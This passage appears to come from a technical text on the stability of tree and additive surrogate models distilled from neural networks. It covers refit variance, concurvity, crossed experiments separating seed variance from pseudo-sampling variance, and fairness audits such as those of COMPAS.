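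For an auditor, the random choice of features at each node creates a more serious problem. Suppose the network uses cholesterol alone and age is merely correlated with it. In a forest with nine features and three per node, about 25% of trees split on age at the root, because the draw there includes age but not cholesterol. "Over 50" then passes a 10% threshold in every refit, although the network doesn't use age. Considering all the features at every node would remove most of these stand-ins, but it would also make the frequencies of truly tied features vary more between refits.

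## How the curves of additive surrogates vary

An additive surrogate has a curve for every feature, so fitting one doesn't require choosing between age and cholesterol. But the curves still vary between refits, which can change what a reader concludes. The age curve might slope upwards in one refit and be flat in the next, even though the predictions barely differ.

### Fitting the curves to a network

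Tan and colleagues distilled networks into two kinds of additive model. The first is built from trees and starts with flat curves. It fits short trees on a single feature, grown on different resamples, to the part of the network's output that the current curves miss. It then adds a small multiple of the trees' average to that feature's curve and moves to the next feature, cycling through all of them many times. The second uses splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, with a penalty on wiggliness.

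The teachers were the large network described earlier and a small network with one hidden layer of eight units. The table gives the root mean squared difference between student and teacher, in units of the teacher's score or logit.

| Data set | Cases | Features | Large network: trees | Large network: splines | Small network: trees | Small network: splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,000 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
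| Loan risk scores | 42,506 | 22 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Magic | 19,000 | 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Pneumonia | 14,199 | 46 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| FICO credit data | 9,861 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two students match the networks about equally well, and their curves look alike. The margins of error on their fidelity scores are at most 0.01, but the paper gives none for the curves. Different curves can have the same fidelity, so the small margins don't show that the curves are stable.

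On the bike data, the additive student's error in predicting real rentals was 0.98, against 0.38 for the large network. Adding terms for pairs of features cut the student's error to 0.60. Demand peaks at commuting hours on working days and around midday at weekends, and a single curve for time of day cannot have both shapes.

### Noise from interactions and thin data

The network's output is the sum of two parts,

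F(X) = A(X) + R(X),

where A is the best additive approximation under the chosen input distribution and R is the remainder. When a tree algorithm evaluates a split on age, the effects of all the other features act as noise. In an additive fit those features have curves of their own, so only the interactions are left over. If a network were purely additive, R would be zero, and sufficiently flexible curves fitted to enough points would come out almost the same every time.

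Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, with both features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The best additive approximation is zero everywhere, so both curves should be flat. However, across samples of 1,000 points, the slope of a straight line fitted for x₁ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.025, because the sampled values of x₂ don't balance exactly. With 100,000 points, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0025.

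The remainder R makes a curve vary most where there are few data points. The height of a curve at age 75 depends mainly on the people near that age, so its standard error is roughly the spread of R there divided by the square root of their number. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted additive models to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending whose model type is not public. Their data covered fewer than 7,000 defendants, of whom 0.5% were over 70 and 19% were women. The surrogate's predictions differed from the score by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. This suggests a standard error of about 0.3 points for the over-70s and about 0.06 for women.

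Fidelity is a poor guide to how much the curves vary. When Tan and colleagues cut the COMPAS training data to 1,000 people, the surrogate's typical error rose only from 2.0 to 2.1. But a sample of that size has about five people over 70, which would raise the curve's standard error at those ages to about 0.9 points.

An analyst who can query the network can easily make the curve more precise for patients over 70. She can have the network label many extra patients in that age range and give each of them a smaller weight in the fit, which keeps the target the same.

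### Bands around a curve

To measure the variation, an analyst refits the surrogate R times with fresh pseudo-samples from the same network. Let ĥᵢ⁽ʳ⁾(x) be the height of feature i's curve at x in refit r, and h̄ᵢ(x) the average height over all refits. The pointwise variance is

sᵢ²(x) = (1/(R − 1)) Σᵣ (ĥᵢ⁽ʳ⁾(x) − h̄ᵢ(x))².

If the refitted heights at x are roughly normal, a band of ±1.96 sᵢ(x) around their average contains about 95% of them. A band around a single refit has to be √2 times as wide to have the same chance of containing a second analyst's curve at x, because both curves vary.

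A pointwise band doesn't cover a whole curve 95% of the time. It may contain 95% of the heights at age 50 and 95% of those at age 70, but a refit that stays inside at 50 can stray outside at 70. If a curve had 20 stretches that varied independently, only 36% of refits would stay inside the band throughout. Neighbouring heights move together, so the true figure depends on how smooth the curves are. For a band that covers whole curves, the analyst can find each refit's largest deviation,

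Mᵣ = maxₓ |ĥᵢ⁽ʳ⁾(x) − h̄ᵢ(x)| / sᵢ(x),

and replace 1.96 with the value that 95% of the Mᵣ stay below. With 20 independent stretches this value is about 3.0. A band that covers all the features' curves at once must be wider still.

*Distill-and-Compare* had to build its bands without fresh data, because its auditors could not query the risk scores. The method, a bootstrap of little bags, repeatedly sets aside part of the data, for example 15%, as a test set. It does this K times. Each time, it splits the remaining 85% into training and validation sets in L different ways and fits a model to each training set. If h̄ₖ(x) is the average height of the L curves from outer split k, and h̄(x) the average over all KL curves, the variance estimate is

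(1/K) Σₖ (h̄ₖ(x) − h̄(x))².

Tan and colleagues used these bands to compare two additive models, one fitted to the COMPAS scores and one fitted to whether people actually reoffended. Both models used data on the same people, so their errors are related, and the variance of the difference between two curves includes a correction for this. The bands for age overlapped between 20 and 70 but not above 70. The bands are pointwise.

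The paper also calls the variance estimate conservative, meaning too large, but with these proportions it may be too small. Random 85% portions of one data set share most of their cases, so for a quantity that behaves like an average, the variance between them is 18% (1/0.85 − 1) of the variance between independent samples. If L is large, the bands would be about 42% of the correct width. Half-sized portions would give the right variance, since 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Fresh pseudo-samples from a network avoid the problem.

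A third approach derives the bands from a single fit. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, study tree-based additive models of the kind that Tan and colleagues used as students. Ordinary boosting adds up its trees. Fang and colleagues use a running average instead, which makes each curve settle, as boosting continues, on a weighted sum of the training outputs. If the height at x is Σⱼ rⱼ(x)yⱼ and each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error is

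σ √(Σⱼ rⱼ(x)²).

For example, if a height is the equally weighted average of 100 outputs, each weight is 0.01 and the standard error is σ/10. The averaging also shrinks the curves, so two of the paper's three algorithms scale them back up.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and five to 20 features, bootstrap intervals from standard software had only 29% to 51% coverage instead of the intended 95%. The new intervals had about 95% coverage and were roughly five to seven times as wide. The comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap. On the paper's real data sets, the true function is unknown, so coverage can only refer to observed outcomes. If the simulations used the same definition, the bootstrap intervals were penalized for missing noise that they are not designed to cover.

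These models were trained on labels, so the results show how the algorithm behaves but don't test distillation. The theory assumes independent errors with constant variance, but a network's outputs have no label noise, and the remainder R depends on the inputs. One version of the theory also requires that the features' effects not overlap, and another excludes features that are nearly interchangeable. These intervals therefore have the least support when features are strongly correlated.

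### Correlated features

Different curves can give nearly the same predictions when features are correlated. Statisticians call this concurvity: a sum of other features' curves can nearly reproduce one feature's curve. Take two features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.988, and a network whose output is simply x₁:

| Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Typical difference from the network |
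|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5x₁ | 0.5x₂ | 0.08 |
| 2x₁ | −x₂ | 0.15 |

All three surrogates explain more than 97% of the variance in the network's output, but x₂ has no effect in the first, raises the prediction in the second and lowers it in the third.

Suppose the network also has interactions with other features, which leave a remainder with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the remainder behaves like independent noise, each fitted slope has a standard deviation of 0.10 across samples of 1,000 points, 6.5 times as much as with uncorrelated features. The sum of the two slopes has a standard deviation of only 0.016. A reader therefore needs far fewer points to trust the joint effect of two correlated features than to trust either curve.

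This variation shrinks as the pseudo-sample grows, unlike the variation caused by an exact tie between tree splits. With 100,000 points, the standard deviation of each slope is 0.010. The division between the curves would remain arbitrary at every sample size only if x₂ were an exact function of x₁.

But the fitting algorithm can leave an effect shared between two features even when the data could separate them. When the curves are straight lines and the steps are small, boosting learns these two features' combined effect about 166 times as fast as it learns the difference between them. If boosting stops once the predictions are good, the result may still be close to the middle row of the table. Such curves can be very stable yet wrong about which feature the network uses.

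An effect added at certain values of one feature can also appear in the curve of a correlated feature. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) doubled the recorded bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, retrained the teacher network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature and in the curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The second bump might come from the distillation, but the retrained network may also have used feeling temperature itself, since either feature would have helped it predict the altered rentals.

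Effects don't always spread in this way. Chicago's police department released data with 16 features and said that its risk score used eight of them. The surrogate in *Distill-and-Compare* had nearly flat curves for the other eight, which included race and sex. The model behind that score is not known to be a neural network.

An analyst can also query the network directly. On the FICO credit data, one curve rose with the number of months since a customer last opened an account, although it was expected to fall. Tan and colleagues varied this feature for each customer while holding the others fixed, and the network's prediction rose for 70% of customers. The same test would separate the effects of temperature and feeling temperature, but it would rely on unlikely combinations of the two.

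### Constants and interactions

Adding 0.1 to the age curve and subtracting 0.1 from the cholesterol curve changes no prediction. Without a convention for such constants, two refits could show the same shapes at different heights, and the pointwise variance would be meaningless. Centring, the usual convention, subtracts each curve's average over the data and adds it to the intercept. Using the same inputs to centre every refit avoids adding sampling noise to the curves. If each refit uses its own 1,000 points, the change of sample alone shifts a curve whose heights have a standard deviation of 0.4 up or down by about 0.013.

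Interactions pose a similar problem, because an additive surrogate has to include their effects in the curves for single features. Suppose a network adds 0.4 to the predicted risk of patients who are over 50 and have high cholesterol, and adds nothing for other patients. If the two factors are independent and a share q of patients have high cholesterol, the best additive surrogate adds 0.4q to the predicted risk of everyone over 50. This is 0.20 if half the patients have high cholesterol and 0.08 if a fifth do. The age curve therefore depends on the input distribution, as a distilled tree does.

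Tan and colleagues tested how interactions affect an additive surrogate's curves, using a known function of independent features. One interaction was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. Averaged over x₃, which was uniform between −1 and 1, this equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which peaks at x₄ = 0. The curve for x₄ distilled from a large network showed this extra peak. The function also contained the term x₁x₂, which averages to zero over either feature and so left both features' curves unchanged.

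A surrogate with terms for pairs of features has more freedom. In the heart disease example, it could put the whole effect into the pair term and leave the curves flat. With A = 1 for patients over 50, C = 1 for high cholesterol, and half of the patients in each group, it could equally use

0.4AC = 0.2A + 0.2C − 0.1 + 0.4(A − 0.5)(C − 0.5).

Both versions give identical predictions, but age has an effect of its own only in the second. Purification always produces the second version, because it moves everything that a single feature's curve can express out of the pair terms and into those curves. Centring similarly moves constants out of the curves and into the intercept. Tan and colleagues cite work by Lengerich and colleagues (2020) in which purification substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in a model of hospital data.

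Purification does not reduce fidelity, and it stops refits from looking different only because the algorithm assigned the same effect to different terms. The purified curves still depend on the input distribution, so the analyst needs to keep that distribution fixed as well.

### Seeds and algorithms

In tree-based students, fitting-seed variance comes from the random resamples and often from a random validation set used to decide when to stop boosting. The running average of Fang and colleagues removes this variance in the long run, because the curves converge to the same limit whatever the seed. A spline fit with a fixed smoothing penalty has no comparable randomness, though choosing the penalty by cross-validation can introduce some.

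Neural additive models, in which a small network produces each curve, also start from random weights. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) explains that concurvity arises easily in these models because the ordinary fit doesn't limit how the curves relate to each other. Fits from two starting points may then have different curves but nearly equal errors, so an analyst who uses such a model as a surrogate should use several seeds across her refits.

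Changing the algorithm can alter the curves more than changing the seed. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine algorithms for additive models on ten classification data sets. They trained on real labels, so their results are about the algorithms, not distillation. The average AUCs of four leading algorithms differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, but their curves could contradict each other.

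On data about reoffending, a boosting algorithm that always picks the most useful feature next estimated almost no effect of race, while splines estimated a strong one, although their AUCs were nearly equal (74.5% and 74.3%). Chang and colleagues explain that the boosting algorithm tends to shift weight onto a few strong features, so an effect of race can end up in the curves of correlated features. The version that cycles through all the features showed a larger effect of race. Greedy trees make a similar all-or-nothing choice between features, though additive models don't require it.

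They also tested the algorithms on labels generated by another fitted additive model, so the true curves were known. This setting is closer to distillation. Each algorithm tended to recover curves best when the labels came from a model of its own kind. Splines did well on smooth curves and badly on jumpy ones, while tree-based models added jumps to a smooth curve. Tree-based models build curves from steps, so these jumps could reappear in every refit, and a narrow band would not reveal the error.

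The disagreement may be smaller when a network supplies the labels. Tan and colleagues found that tree and spline students of the same network had similar curves. A network's outputs lack the noise of real outcomes, so the choice of fitting algorithm affects the curves less. An analyst can check this by fitting both kinds of student to the same pseudo-sample and comparing their curves.

### What each remedy costs

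Averaging is more useful for additive surrogates than for trees, because the average of 100 additive models is still an additive model with one curve per feature, whereas the average of 100 trees is no longer a readable tree. If each refit uses a fresh pseudo-sample, averaging R refits divides the pointwise variance by R and adds no bias. Bagging within one pseudo-sample removes much of the jaggedness of individual trees and the variation from seeds, but not the error in the pseudo-sample itself. Neither kind of averaging corrects a bias that all the fits share, such as an effect divided between two correlated features.

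Smoothing reduces variance most where points are few, because it estimates each height partly from neighbouring points. It also introduces bias where the true curve changes sharply. In the intensive-care data that Chang and colleagues used, someone had replaced missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement in healthier patients, so the true risk drops sharply at 332. Tree-based curves showed the drop, but the splines were too smooth to show it and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Chang and colleagues also found that splines can extrapolate too confidently where data are sparse, so a smooth curve at the edge of a feature's range isn't necessarily reliable.

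Networks can learn sharp changes too. Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data in which experts had divided some measurements into intervals, then gave the additive student the original measurements. The student's curves recovered the intervals. Heavy smoothing might have hidden them, and an analyst who can label more points needs less smoothing.

A concurvity penalty selects among curves that predict almost equally well. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* penalises correlation between the contributions of different features, with a parameter λ that sets how much fidelity the analyst gives up for lower correlation. In the table of curve pairs, the penalty would favour the first row, where x₁ has the whole effect. But if the network used both features equally, with an output of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, a surrogate with only x₁ and one with only x₂ would fit equally well. A strong penalty could then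 make refits switch between these surrogates, each of which would hide the network's use of one feature. An auditor concerned with race and a correlated feature such as postcode may do better to omit the penalty and report the joint effect of the two.

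## Separating variation in the surrogate from variation in the network

An age curve that rises in all 100 refits to one network has a narrow band around it. But the curve might have been flat if the hospital had trained that network from another random seed, and more refits to the original network could not show this. To find out, an analyst has to retrain the network as well as refit the surrogate, then work out how much variation comes from each step.

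### A crossed experiment

The analyst trains M networks on the same data from different seeds and draws R sets of synthetic inputs. Every network labels every set, and she fits a surrogate to each of the M × R results. Statisticians call this design crossed because it combines every network with every set of inputs. At a given input, the prediction (or curve height) of the surrogate for network m and input set r is

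hₘᵣ = μ + aₘ + bᵣ + cₘᵣ.

Here μ is the average over all possible networks and input sets. The shift aₘ is due to network m, bᵣ is the shift that input set r causes whichever network labels it, and cₘᵣ is peculiar to the combination. If set r contains few older patients, for example, all the surrogates fitted to it may be too low at age 75. The three shifts average zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single surrogate is

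σₐ² + σ_b² + σ_c².

The teacher variance is σₐ², and the other two terms make up the pseudo-sampling variance. Random choices in the fitting algorithm add to σ_c².

The obvious estimate of σₐ² is B, the variance of the M network averages, but it is too large when R is finite. Each average still contains some of the cₘᵣ, so the expected value of B is σₐ² + σ_c²/R. The bᵣ cancel because every network's average contains the same ones. To correct B, the analyst calculates

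I = Σₘᵣ (hₘᵣ − h̄ₘ − h̄ᵣ + h̄)² / ((M − 1)(R − 1)),

where h̄ₘ is the average for network m, h̄ᵣ the average for input set r, and h̄ the overall average. The expected value of I is σ_c², so B − I/R estimates the teacher variance without bias. In the same way, the variance of the R input-set averages, minus I/M, estimates σ_b².

If she draws fresh inputs for every surrogate instead, the bᵣ no longer cancel. She should then subtract W/R from B, where W is the average variance among surrogates of the same network. This correction can be large. With W = 20 and R = 4 surrogates per network, the averages would have a variance of 5 even if all the networks were identical, so if she observes B = 6, her estimate of the teacher variance is only 1. If the estimate is negative, she has detected no teacher variance.

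### An invented example

These invented figures are the risk of heart disease, in per cent, that 12 surrogates give for the same patient:

| | Inputs 1 | Inputs 2 | Inputs 3 | Inputs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 62 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Network B | 68 | 65 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| Network C | 60 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |

The three network averages have a variance of 21, and I is 0.33, so the teacher variance is 21 − 0.33/4 = 20.9. The estimate of σ_b² is 3.0, because the first set of inputs gives high values for all three networks. Teacher variance is therefore 86% of the total variance of 24.3, and larger pseudo-samples could remove at most the other 14%.

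For the curves of an additive model, the analyst centres them all on the same inputs and repeats the calculation at each value of the feature. She can then draw one band for variation across refits to the same network and a wider one that also includes variation from retraining the network.

Three networks are too few for a reliable estimate. If the network averages are roughly normal, a 95% interval for their true variance runs from (M − 1)B/χ²_high to (M − 1)B/χ²_low, where the two χ² values cut off 2.5% at each end of a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom:

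| Networks | Interval, as a multiple of B |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

Fitting more surrogates to the same networks doesn't narrow this interval. Once R is large enough to make the correction small, the analyst should use any further computation to train more networks.

### Comparing trees

Trees have no average from which to measure deviations, but an analyst can compare them in pairs. For numbers, the average squared difference between two surrogates depends on what they share:

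| Pair of surrogates | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|
| Same network, different inputs | 2(σ_b² + σ_c²) |
| Different networks, same inputs | 2(σₐ² + σ_c²) |
| Different networks, different inputs | 2(σₐ² + σ_b² + σ_c²) |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row leaves 2σₐ². For trees, the analyst makes the same subtraction but replaces the squared difference with a tree distance, or with a score that is 1 if two structures differ and 0 if they match. This needs no correction for finite R, because no tree is compared with itself. With the 0-or-1 score, if two networks produce structure s with probabilities pₛ and qₛ, the expected result is ½Σₛ(pₛ − qₛ)², which is zero only if both networks produce each structure with the same probability.

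Pooling all the trees and counting structures would lose this information. Suppose that age is at the root of half of all the trees from ten networks, and cholesterol is at the root of the rest. There are two very different ways this could happen:

| | Roots differ, same network | Roots differ, different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Every network gives age in 50% of refits | 50% | 50% |
| Five networks give age in 90% and five in 10% | 18% | 54% |

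In the top row, the networks are alike and all the variation comes from the pseudo-samples. In the bottom row, most of it comes from the networks. To compute a confidence interval, the analyst should resample whole networks, each with all its trees, because trees distilled from the same network are not independent evidence about how results vary with retraining.

Larger pseudo-samples can move an analyst from the top row towards the bottom one. Suppose age and cholesterol are tied on average over all possible seeds, but retraining shifts age's true lead by a standard deviation of s = 0.002. If n is the number of points and one point's term in the comparison has a standard deviation σ of 0.59, as in the earlier heart disease example, two refits to the same network choose the same root with probability

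½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = s²/(s² + σ²/n).

| Points per split | Same root, same network | Same root, different networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 87% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 96% | 50% |

With ten million points, repeated distillations of the same network almost always produce the same root split, but which split that is depends on the network's training seed. An auditor who tested only one network would call the tree stable and miss this dependence on the seed.

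### Adding the training sample

Networks trained on the same patients share whatever is unusual about those patients, so changing the seed reveals only part of the teacher variance. To measure the rest, the analyst needs K training samples, with M networks trained on each sample and R surrogates fitted to each network. Drawing fresh inputs for every surrogate is simplest. Let V₁ be the average variance of the network averages within a training sample, and V₂ the variance of the K training-sample averages. The expected value of V₂ is the variance due to training data plus the expected value of V₁ divided by M. If V₁ is 21, as in the invented example, V₂ is 16 and M is 3, the estimated variance due to training data is 16 − 21/3 = 9.

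Cheaper designs leave some sources mixed together:

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One network, many surrogates | Pseudo-sampling variance for that network | All teacher variance |
| Many seeds, one surrogate each | The sum of seed and pseudo-sampling variance | How the sum divides |
| Many seeds, many surrogates each, one training sample | Seed and pseudo-sampling variance | The effect of other training data |
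| Many training samples, one new seed for each, many surrogates | Pseudo-sampling variance, and the sum of seed and data variance | How that sum divides |

A study of one network cannot even put an upper limit on teacher variance. The four surrogates of network A give a 95% interval of 57% to 63% for that network's average. Fitting more surrogates to network A would narrow the interval around 60%, but a retrained network had an average of 66%.

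An analyst with only one data set can simulate new training samples by resampling it, but training with five seeds on each of 50 resamples requires 250 networks. She also has to keep the perturbed rows and candidate cuts fixed so that only the networks change.

### Seed variation and data variation in networks

Networks vary between seeds partly because training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, call the resulting differences procedural variability and distinguish them from data variability, which comes from the choice of training sample. They show that averaging the predictions of m networks trained on the same data gives a variance of

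data variance + (seed variance)/m.

Averaging networks trained with different random seeds reduces part of the teacher variance without the new training data that Zhou and colleagues (2022) considered necessary, but the average still varies with the training sample.

More training data may do little to reduce seed variance. An earlier draft of *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) estimated seed variance and data variance on simulated data with 200 to 1,000 training cases. The data variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases, but the seed variance hardly changed. With 1,000 cases, the seed variance was about half the data variance with two features and about eight times the data variance with 32. It was also larger than the data variance on five real data sets, including Boston house prices, and about 20 times as large on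 wine data. Each estimate is for a single test input. Huang and colleagues now describe the draft as preliminary and consider its assumption that the two sources are uncorrelated too restrictive. An analyst should therefore measure seed variance on several training samples rather than assume that one is typical.

In the 2023 paper, they remove seed variance with one extra network instead of many. Their theory covers extremely wide networks trained to convergence on all the data at once, where random starting weights are the only source of seed variation. The trained network's prediction at x is then

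h(x) = s(x) + k(x)ᵀ(y − s),

where s(x) is its output before training, s lists those untrained outputs for the training cases, y lists the labels, and the weights k(x) depend only on the training inputs. The analyst trains another network from the same starting weights but with every label set to zero, which gives s(x) − k(x)ᵀs. Subtracting this from h(x) leaves k(x)ᵀy, which no longer depends on the starting weights. The subtraction works in this form because untrained outputs average zero over random starting weights.

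In a simulation with eight features and 1,024 training cases, the mean squared error was 0.00085 for one network, 0.00038 for an average of five and 0.00020 for the corrected predictor. An analyst could distil the corrected predictor by labelling each input with both networks. However, each hidden layer in these simulations had 32 neurons per training case (32,768 here), and the correction may be less accurate for ordinary networks trained in small batches.

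### What other kinds of explanation suggest

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, compared the effect of retraining a network with that of repeating its explanation. The networks used records of students' clicks to predict whether they would pass online courses. The counterfactual explanations identified small changes to a student's record that would alter the prediction, and gave each feature an importance score.

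For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. She then took the best network for each course and reran the explainer on it with five seeds. The importance scores varied much more between networks than between explainer seeds. In two courses, the explainer seed made almost no difference. In one course, the total time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another, although the networks' accuracy barely differed.

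Swamy varied the explainer seed for only one network per course, so the experiment was not crossed. The scores from the five networks also include some explainer variation, but too little to account for the difference.

Swamy also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs designed to mislead the network. In one course, this cut the share of features with noticeable importance from 18% to 5%. The scores varied less between seeds in some courses but not all. The method reduces teacher variance by changing how the network learns, so only someone who controls the training can use it.

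Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on the same texts in each setting. The random seed changed the order of the texts, the neurons switched off during training and the starting weights of the final layer. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and gives each word a relevance score. This method always gives the same scores for the same network and text, so all the variation in the scores for a given text came from training.

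Loncour and colleagues kept only models with similar accuracy and texts that all of these models labelled identically. For each text, they measured how closely one model's explanation scores correlated with the average of the others. When the models had to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the correlation was close to 1. When the second class was defined only by the absence of "John", the explanations for that class had a correlation of about 0.7. If the scores are a shared pattern plus independent noise, two individual models would then correlate at only about 0.7², or 0.49. Stability also differed between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary.

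Both studies found that networks with similar accuracy can have different explanations. This is likely to be true of surrogates too, though the sizes of the effects may differ. Relevance propagation uses a network's internal weights, so it can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs, whereas a surrogate depends only on outputs and would be the same for both. Counterfactual explanations depend on a network's outputs near one student, while a surrogate is fitted over a whole distribution, which may smooth out local differences between networks.

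Other differences could make surrogates less stable. A small change in the network's outputs can change which split is chosen when candidates are nearly tied. The analyst may also sample synthetic inputs far from the training data, where retrained networks need not give the same outputs. Each surrogate also depends on a random set of inputs, so refitting it could account for a larger share of the variation than it did in Swamy's study.

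### Two teachers for the same houses

Lu and Lee distilled a random forest and a support vector machine, both trained on the same 506 observations of Boston house prices, into separate trees. The forest had a mean squared error of 10.9 in cross-validation and the support vector machine had 13.4, both well below the 23.2 of a linear regression. Lu and Lee used the same repeated-sampling procedure to stabilise the top splits of both trees.

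| Teacher | Three most important features in its tree |
|---|---|
| Random forest | Share of lower-status residents, number of rooms, air pollution |
| Support vector machine | Share of lower-status residents, crime rate, number of rooms |

The procedure controls only the randomness in the pseudo-samples, so it cannot make trees distilled from different teachers match. Someone who saw only one tree would list pollution among the main influences on price if the tree came from the forest, but crime if it came from the other teacher.

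Lu and Lee regard both interpretations as valid. They suggest that an estate consultant could use the tree distilled from the forest for a client interested in the environment and the other tree for one worried about safety. Each tree may describe its teacher well, but a client's interests don't show whether pollution or crime affects prices more. The consultant should at least mention that a comparably accurate model led to a different answer.

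The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the type of model. It used one forest and one support vector machine, and a forest trained on another 506 observations might also have led to a tree with crime near the top. Attributing the difference to model type would require training both types on each of several samples.

### A stopping rule for forests

A surrogate may copy noise that its teacher picked up from the training sample. When the teacher is a random forest, Zhou and colleagues (2018) can test for this at each node without retraining. They check whether the forest's predictions vary within the node by more than their sampling error. If the predictions don't vary by more than this, splitting the node further may only describe noise.

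The test draws s = 10 points from the node and records the forest's predictions μ̂ for them. It also needs Σ̂, an estimate of how the errors in those predictions vary together. A forest provides this almost for free if each tree is grown on a random portion of the data. Comparing the trees that used a particular case with those that did not shows how much the predictions depend on that case. The test statistic is

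t = (Cμ̂)ᵀ(CΣ̂C)⁻¹(Cμ̂),

where C subtracts the average prediction. A large t means that the predictions differ by more than their errors can explain. With two points, for example, predictions of 0.60 and 0.70 are easily compatible with a constant if their difference has a standard error of 0.08, but not if it is 0.02. Zhou and colleagues repeat the test on ten sets of points and average the p-values.

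The formula needs a small correction because subtracting the average removes one dimension, which leaves CΣ̂C without an ordinary inverse. With a generalised inverse, t has s − 1 degrees of freedom rather than the s that Zhou and colleagues use. For ten points, this lowers the 5% threshold from 18.3 to 16.9, so their version is slightly too cautious.

They tested the rule on 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each. The average response was −1 if the first of two features was below 0.5 and +1 otherwise, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each forest had 10,000 trees, each grown on 200 cases. The rule allowed the correct root split in 497 of the 500 trees, a power of 0.994, and allowed no further splits. A test with an exact 5% error rate would have allowed about 50 false splits among 1,000 child nodes. Averaging the p-values makes the rule much more conservative than such a test, so it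 may also miss weak but real variation.

On the depression questionnaire and the reoffending data, the trees reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large. The forests still had structure that the trees did not show.

A significant result means that the node is worth splitting, but a retrained forest could still lead to a different split. For example, age and cholesterol could be equally good features to split on in a node where the forest's predictions clearly vary. Such a tie could not occur in the simulation because only one feature mattered. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a teacher trained on a new sample would lead to a different tree. They note that answering this would require including the covariance of the teacher's predictions in the split test and finding a readable way to show variation between trees.

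A network has no collection of trees from which to estimate Σ̂. Zhou and colleagues say that the rule would work for any teacher whose predictions are approximately normal with a known variance, but that they know of few such results. An analyst could estimate Σ̂ from retrained networks, but would need at least ten for a test with ten points, and many more for a reliable estimate.

Testing one split at a time takes fewer networks. The analyst finds the split using one network, then measures the difference between the average outputs on its two sides in several others, each trained on its own sample. Using a separate network to find the split avoids favouring a difference that was large by chance. If the five other networks give differences of 9, 4, 7, 12 and 8 percentage points, the average is 8 with a standard error of 1.3. The average is therefore 6.1 standard errors from zero, more than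 the 2.8 that a 5% test with five networks requires.

The confidence intervals of Huang and colleagues could provide such a test with as few as four trained networks. The analyst splits the training data in half and trains two networks on each half, the second to correct the first. Their theory covers the whole prediction function when the number of training cases is large, so the same calculation should work for a difference between two averages. But with only two halves to compare, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the test would detect only a very large difference.

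### Averaging networks before distilling

An analyst who has trained several networks could average their outputs and distil the average. This makes sense if the hospital uses the average to make predictions, or if she wants to know what this training method tends to learn from the data. But if the hospital uses only one of the networks, the average is a different model from the one that needs explaining.

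Suppose ten networks are equally accurate, but only one raises its risk estimate by 20 percentage points for patients of one race. Averaging the ten networks' estimates shrinks the effect to 2 points, and a small tree distilled from the average would probably leave it out. An auditor who distilled each network separately could report that race appeared in the tree for one network in ten. If that network is the one in use, an auditor who saw only the tree for the average would probably miss the effect of race.

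Averaging can also produce behaviour that no single network has. If four of the ten networks predict disease from age alone and six from cholesterol alone, the average predicted risk for an older patient with low cholesterol is 40%, although each network predicts either 0% or 100%.

If one split is better on average across seeds, averaging the networks' outputs makes a tree choose it more reliably. Suppose splitting on age beats splitting on cholesterol by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between seeds. Age is then the better split for about 84% of single networks. If the networks differ only slightly, averaging their outputs roughly averages these margins, and age is the better split for 99.9% of averages of nine networks.

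If the two features are tied on average over all possible seeds, averaging networks makes the tree harder to reproduce. One feature's typical lead over the other is a fifth as large in an average of 25 networks as in a single network, so separating the features takes about 25 times as many points. With a million points, two refits to the average would choose the same root about 60% of the time, compared with 87% for a single network. Another analyst who averaged 25 different networks would still have an even chance of finding the other feature ahead.

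With additive surrogates, an analyst often doesn't have to choose between averaging the networks and reporting on each one separately. A spline fit with a fixed smoothing penalty is linear in the network's outputs, so if all the fits use the same inputs, the average of the networks' separate curves is exactly the curve for the averaged network. In classification, this holds if she averages the logits instead of the probabilities. She can plot every network's curve and the average on one graph, highlighting the network in use.

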